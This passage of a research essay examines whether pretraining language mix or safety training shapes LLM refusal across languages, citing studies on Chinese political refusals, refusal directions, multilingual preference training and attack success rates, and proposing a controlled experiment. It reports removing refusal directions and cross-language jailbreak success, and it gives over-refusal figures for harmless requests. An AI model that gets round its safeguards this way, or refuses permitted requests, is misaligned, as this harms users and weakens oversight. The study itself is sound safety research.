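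Frank's own results show that small prompt sets can be misleading. In a wider screen of 46 models, Frank tested Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on eight politically sensitive prompts and eight comparable Western prompts. The model refused the politically sensitive prompts 88 percentage points more often. With 32 prompts of each kind, the difference was 9 points.

A higher refusal rate in Chinese is not unique to Chinese companies' models, as Phi-4-mini shows. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT models refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese, whereas Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Both Chinese models did refuse more questions about Chinese figures than about others. If a large share of Chinese text caused political refusals, we might expect Qwen to refuse most in Chinese, but the subject of the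 question seems to matter more. (Some of these refusals were admissions that the model did not know the person.)

Refusal rates also miss much of the difference between models' English and Chinese answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models often deflected political requests in Chinese by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified answers. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Human reviewers working with Frank judged that 94% of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers contained propaganda and that none were refusals. A refusal direction found by looking for words like "sorry" would miss most of this behaviour.

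### Safety training or Chinese text?

Recognising a politically sensitive topic does not seem to require training by a Chinese company. Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, the probes averaged 94% to 100% accuracy in eight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The models differ much more in how they respond than in whether they recognise the topic.

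01.AI pretrained the Yi models on English and Chinese. Frank's probes could detect political content in Yi-1.5, yet the model refused no political questions in English and only one of the 16 in Chinese. Frank concludes that its developers never trained it to act on what it detects. If so, pretraining on plenty of Chinese text does not by itself produce political refusals. But Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, and Yi may refuse less in general. Cyberey and Evans measured an average refusal probability of 0.66 for a smaller Yi-1.5 model on harmful English prompts, compared with 0.91 for Qwen2.5 and 0.92 for Llama 3.1.

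DeepSeek's smaller models allow a closer comparison because DeepSeek did not pretrain them from scratch. The 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5 refused 32% of politically sensitive prompts and 23% of harmful ones. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 44% and 26%, respectively. On other harmful prompts, Qwen2.5's own chat model refused about nine in ten, so models with much the same pretraining can differ greatly in what they refuse. DeepSeek-R1-70B is even more useful because it was built on a Llama model, whose original corpus was overwhelmingly English. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* lists it as refusing topics that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and lists a Llama model as answering them. DeepSeek's later training must therefore have introduced these refusals.

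The habit of leaving a marked reasoning section empty on political topics also almost certainly comes from post-training, because that is when models learn to write in such a section.

Later training can also change the political slant of answers. Frank describes GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 as having the same architecture but different later training. The two models refused about the same number of Chinese prompts, but GLM-4's answers were almost neutral (1.08), while GLM-Z1's leaned heavily towards the official position (3.75). A single judge model gave these ratings, and in another of Frank's tests it found about three times as many evasive answers as a human rater did. Still, such a bias is unlikely to explain so large a difference between two models that answered the same questions.

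The corpus could still strongly influence answers that are not outright refusals. Censorship limits what people in China can publish about these topics, so a model could learn the official account from ordinary Chinese web pages. It is less likely to learn from those pages how an assistant declines a question. Chinese text might therefore explain part of Qwen2.5's slant in Chinese, even if safety training explains most political refusals. Training on Chinese text does not make such a slant inevitable, since the reviewers judged 88% of GLM-4's Chinese answers accurate and found no propaganda in them.

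## Telling the effect of pretraining from the effect of safety training

Released models with different language mixes have usually had different safety training too, and developers rarely disclose which languages they used for it. Comparing Llama with Qwen therefore can't show whether pretraining or safety training shaped refusal. Researchers have learned more by examining models before safety training, and by varying the safety examples used on the same pretrained model. Their results suggest that models start to recognise harm during pretraining, but that safety training can greatly change how often they refuse in a language even when the pretraining mix stays the same.

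### Refusal before safety training

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) found that neurons involved in refusal in four Qwen3 models already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before safety training. The test was easy because the prompts were in English and the harmless ones were everyday instructions.

Safety training does more than connect an existing signal to a refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, so researchers can compute a refusal direction from them. But that direction had only a limited effect on the same model after safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three training methods in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction, and all of these differed from the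 pretrained model's.

Two models with the same language mix could end up with different refusal directions just because their developers used different training methods. To find out whether safety training makes directions similar across languages, researchers could compute the harmful-minus-harmless directions in English and Chinese before and after safety training. If the two directions were already nearly parallel in the pretrained model, safety training could not be the cause.

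### Safety training in English alone

Early results suggested that safety training in one language was enough. Oppong and colleagues cite 2024 work by Dang and colleagues as evidence that preference training in English also improves refusal in other languages. In preference training, a model learns to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

Later results were more mixed. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 preference training in English, then repeated the training with an extra term that encourages the model to represent translations of the same prompt similarly. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

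| Model and training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Urdu | Swahili | Kurdish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 93.3 | 96.1 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5, English only | 99.4 | 98.3 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5, with the extra term | 99.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 2, original | 95.6 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 2, English only | 95.0 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
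| Gemma 2, with the extra term | 98.3 | 98.4 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 95.0 |

To compute the extra term, Bu and colleagues took the last token's vector for each translation of a prompt, passed it through a small learned projection and scaled it to length 1. They then calculated the singular values of the set, which measure how far the vectors extend along a series of perpendicular axes. If all the vectors point the same way, only the first singular value, σ₁, is above zero. The term is

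*consistency loss = −log(e^(σ₁/τ) / sum of e^(σ/τ) over all singular values)*

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. With two languages whose vectors have a cosine of *c*, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). If τ is 1, the loss is 0.69 for vectors at a right angle, 0.43 for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.22 for vectors that point the same way. Reducing the loss therefore pulls the languages together.

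English-only training raised Qwen2.5's score in Swahili by about one percentage point. With the extra term, the score reached 92.8%, although the researchers added only translated prompts, without Swahili answers. The whole procedure used about 1.8 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pretraining, so Qwen2.5 did not need much more Swahili text to start giving safe answers in Swahili.

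A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score, so the result does not settle the dispute over whether Qwen2.5 recognises harm in Swahili.

English-only safety training also had less effect on other languages in larger models. Averaged over Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, it raised the share of safe answers by 22 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 14 in the 3-billion model and 10 in the 7-billion model. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how well safety training carries over between languages in large ones.

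### Changing the language of the safety examples

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the language of the safety examples while keeping the model fixed. They started with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Averaged over 12 European languages, these models complied with 59% and 68% of harmful requests. They then gave the models preference training in which the preferred answer to a harmful request was always a refusal.

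In one set of experiments, the smaller model was trained separately on each language, with about 2,900 examples each time. The averages in the last column come from the paper's attack success rates.

| Language of the safety examples | Attack success in that language | Average in the other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
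| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Training examples in English carried over best to other languages. In seven of the other 11 languages, they worked better than examples in the language itself. Attack success in Latvian fell to 6.2% after training in English and to 8.1% after training in Latvian. Attack success in English was 35% after training in Latvian.

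The starting model was the same each time, so these results are some of the best evidence that the effect of a safety example depends on its language. The ranking partly fits the language mix of pretraining. English dominates Llama's pretraining, and Krasnodębska and colleagues describe Latvian and Lithuanian as the most underrepresented of the 12 languages. But Italian examples carried over less well than Polish ones, so the amount of pretraining text in a language can't be the only factor. Examples also carried over better between related languages. After training on Czech examples, attack success was 6.1% in Slovak and 15.5% in Italian.

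The English advantage could also come from Meta's original safety training, which was mostly in English for Llama 2 and may have been for later models. Removing the refusal direction does not undo everything a model learned from that training, and new English examples might reactivate what remains. Repeating the experiment on models that have never had safety training would rule this out.

Some of the improvement also came with a switch away from the language of the question. After English-only training, the share of answers in that language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The smaller model may partly have learned to refuse in English rather than in German.

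Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English examples alone are not enough. This holds for the larger model, where English-only training left attack success at 19.8% in Slovenian and 5.1% on average, compared with 0.5% after training on all 12 languages. But the 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage. In the smaller model, attack success was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on all 12 languages (3.5%), although the paper's text describes the 12-language set as best for both models.

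A further run used only the 11 languages other than English. Attack success in English still fell from 74.7% to 2.5% in the smaller model and from 81.1% to 2.4% in the larger one. Training in other languages can therefore restore refusal in English, which is hard to explain if refusal is language-bound. In an English-anchored model, this could happen only if that training also changed the English mechanism.

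### The same safety data in different models

If the language mix of pretraining limits safety in other languages, models with different mixes should still differ after identical safety training. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on the same safety data in 44 languages. The models included Apertus, which was pretrained on more than 1,000 languages, Llama 3.1, whose corpus was overwhelmingly English, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows results on a test in 60 languages. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests a model refuses.

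| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8 billion) | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

After this training, the gap in attack success between the best and worst models fell from 19 percentage points to less than two. Much of Olmo 3's improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds, but Llama 3.1 barely increased its refusals of harmless requests and the two Apertus models reduced theirs. The models improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included.

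The results before this training do not follow the language mix either. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus complied with 8.5% of the original English requests and 13.0% of the translated ones. For a Llama 3.3 model of the same size, the figures were 13.0% and 5.3%, so the model with the much broader mix had the larger disadvantage outside English. (The translated requests also used new harmful terms, so they are not exact equivalents.)

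These experiments measured only behaviour. Two models could refuse equally often in Thai even if one did so through a mechanism shared by all languages and the other through English.

### AfriqueQwen

Continued pretraining offers another way to separate the effects of the two stages, because it changes the language mix of an existing model. In part of their study, Oppong and colleagues examined AfriqueQwen, an 8-billion-parameter model for African languages. They found that it answered harmful requests even in English, and that harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic did not lie near the harmful English ones.

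AfriqueQwen had no safety training to lose, so the English result is not evidence that the new text removed any. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report making the model from the pretrained version of Qwen3, not the chat version, and giving it no instruction training. Oppong and colleagues also note in their appendix that it lacks safety training.

The new corpus had about 26 billion tokens and covered 20 African languages, plus English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. It did not include Twi. Hausa, Swahili and Amharic each received about 1.07 billion tokens, as much as English, although the researchers reached the Hausa total by repeating 500 million tokens. Native speakers found AfriqueQwen's understanding relatively strong in Hausa and Swahili but weak in Twi and Amharic. Amharic had as much text as Swahili, so quantity alone can't explain the difference between those two.

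The evidence that AfriqueQwen lacks a shared region for harm is weak. Oppong and colleagues plotted its activations at layer 20 on a plane fitted to the English prompts, and the African languages formed their own clusters. But languages in separate clusters can still have parallel harm directions, and the researchers did not report cosines between these directions for AfriqueQwen.

Researchers could give AfriqueQwen and the original pretrained Qwen3 the same English safety training, then test refusal in Hausa. If AfriqueQwen refused more reliably, the additional pretraining would be the likely cause. Twi could serve as a control, since its share of the data did not change. Yu and colleagues also adapted Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, so researchers could repeat the comparison in those model families.

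### Translating part of a request

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on which part of a request is in English. They split each of 190 harmful requests into what the user asks for, such as "write a script", and the harmful action it concerns. They translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the other in English. A positive number in the table means the model refused more often when the harmful action stayed in English.

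| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | within 2 points of zero | within 2 points of zero |

The DeepSeek result is what we would expect if plenty of Chinese text helps a model recognise harm in Chinese. The difference between DeepSeek's Spanish and Chinese figures remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But Mistral Small 4, from a French company, shows the same pattern with a larger gap, so something other than a large share of Chinese text could produce it.

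The harmful action is also usually the longer part of the request. Its Chinese translation averaged 14.3 characters in these requests, compared with 6.1 for the other part, so translating it leaves less of the prompt in English. Of the eight figures, only Mistral's for Spanish remained statistically significant after correction across all four models.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretraining could affect whether a model recognises harmful content, while the languages used in safety training could affect whether it then refuses. They did not measure or vary either one, and they write that testing these explanations would require controlled comparisons of both.

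### An experiment that could decide

A controlled comparison would vary the language mix and the language of safety training independently. Researchers could pretrain otherwise identical models on English and Chinese in ratios of 90 to 10, 50 to 50 and 10 to 90. They would then give one copy of each model safety training only in English and another copy safety training only in Chinese. The 40 bilingual models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained had this kind of matched design, but they were too small to refuse and never had safety training.

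All six models would need the same tokenizer, and the English and Chinese text should contain similar amounts of harmful material. Each safety example should appear in both languages, with half written first in English and half in Chinese, so that translated phrasing does not affect only one language. Before safety training, every model should get the same instruction training in both languages.

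English and Chinese alone would not be enough for the measurements. With two languages there is only one angle between refusal directions, and it would be small in both a language-general and an anchored model. The corpus should therefore include a small, fixed amount of other languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, which share a script with neither. Researchers could then calculate

*anchor score = cosine(Arabic, English) − cosine(Arabic, Chinese)*

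The score would be 0.8 − 0.64 = +0.16 with the cosines from the earlier example of an English anchor, and −0.16 with a Chinese anchor.

| English to Chinese | Safety training | Score if pretraining sets the anchor | Score if safety training sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | English | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| 90 to 10 | Chinese | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| 50 to 50 | English | about 0 | +0.16 |
| 50 to 50 | Chinese | about 0 | −0.16 |
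| 10 to 90 | English | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| 10 to 90 | Chinese | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Llama 2 resembles the first row, where the two explanations predict the same score. The second and fifth rows are the most informative, because their dominant language differs from the language of safety training. If both stages matter, the scores in those rows should fall between the two predictions.

The score would be near zero in both a language-general and a language-bound model, but the other measurements would distinguish them.

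| | Language-general | Anchored | Language-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction angle | Small between all languages in all six models | Arabic closer to the anchor than to the other main language | Close to a right angle between all languages |
| Neuron overlap | Arabic shares as many safety neurons with English as with Chinese | Arabic shares more with the anchor | No better than chance |
| Probe transfer | English and Chinese probes work equally well in Arabic | The anchor's probe works better | Both near 0.5 in Arabic |

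In an anchored model, the neuron and probe results should switch from English to Chinese in the same rows as the anchor score. Researchers should also mask the shared neurons and remove the directions to test whether refusal depends on them. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports this kind of dependence for safety pathways. Languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages were safer before masking, and masking the shared pathways did more damage in those languages.

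Noise could produce a false anchor, because the Chinese direction in the 90-to-10 model would probably be less accurate than the English one. To check this, researchers could compute each direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and measure how well the halves agree:

*corrected cosine = measured cosine / √(agreement in language A × agreement in language B)*

The measured cosine here also compares directions computed from half the prompts. Suppose Arabic has a true cosine of 0.9 with both English and Chinese, and the halves agree at 0.95 in English, 0.7 in Arabic and 0.6 in Chinese. The measured cosines would then be 0.73 with English and 0.58 with Chinese, giving an anchor score of +0.15. That is almost the same as for a real English anchor, but the correction would reduce it to zero.

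Some models may also refuse too rarely in Arabic to give a usable refusal direction, as Qwen2.5 did in Tajik. Researchers could still test whether the English or Chinese direction produces refusals in Arabic, and check for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Researchers would need several pretraining runs for each ratio, because a difference between a single 90-to-10 model and a single 10-to-90 model could be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) offers a design they could copy, with three pretraining runs on the same data recipe and four versions of each that differ in the random seed of their later training. They could then check whether models with different language mixes differ more from each other than models with the same mix do.

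The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. Three runs for each of the three ratios would take about 17,000 hours on one modern graphics processor at 400 trillion operations per second, or about 11 days on 64 processors, the most that Yu and colleagues used. A second set of larger models would need more computing, but it would show whether safety training carries over less well between languages as models grow, as it did in Qwen2.5.
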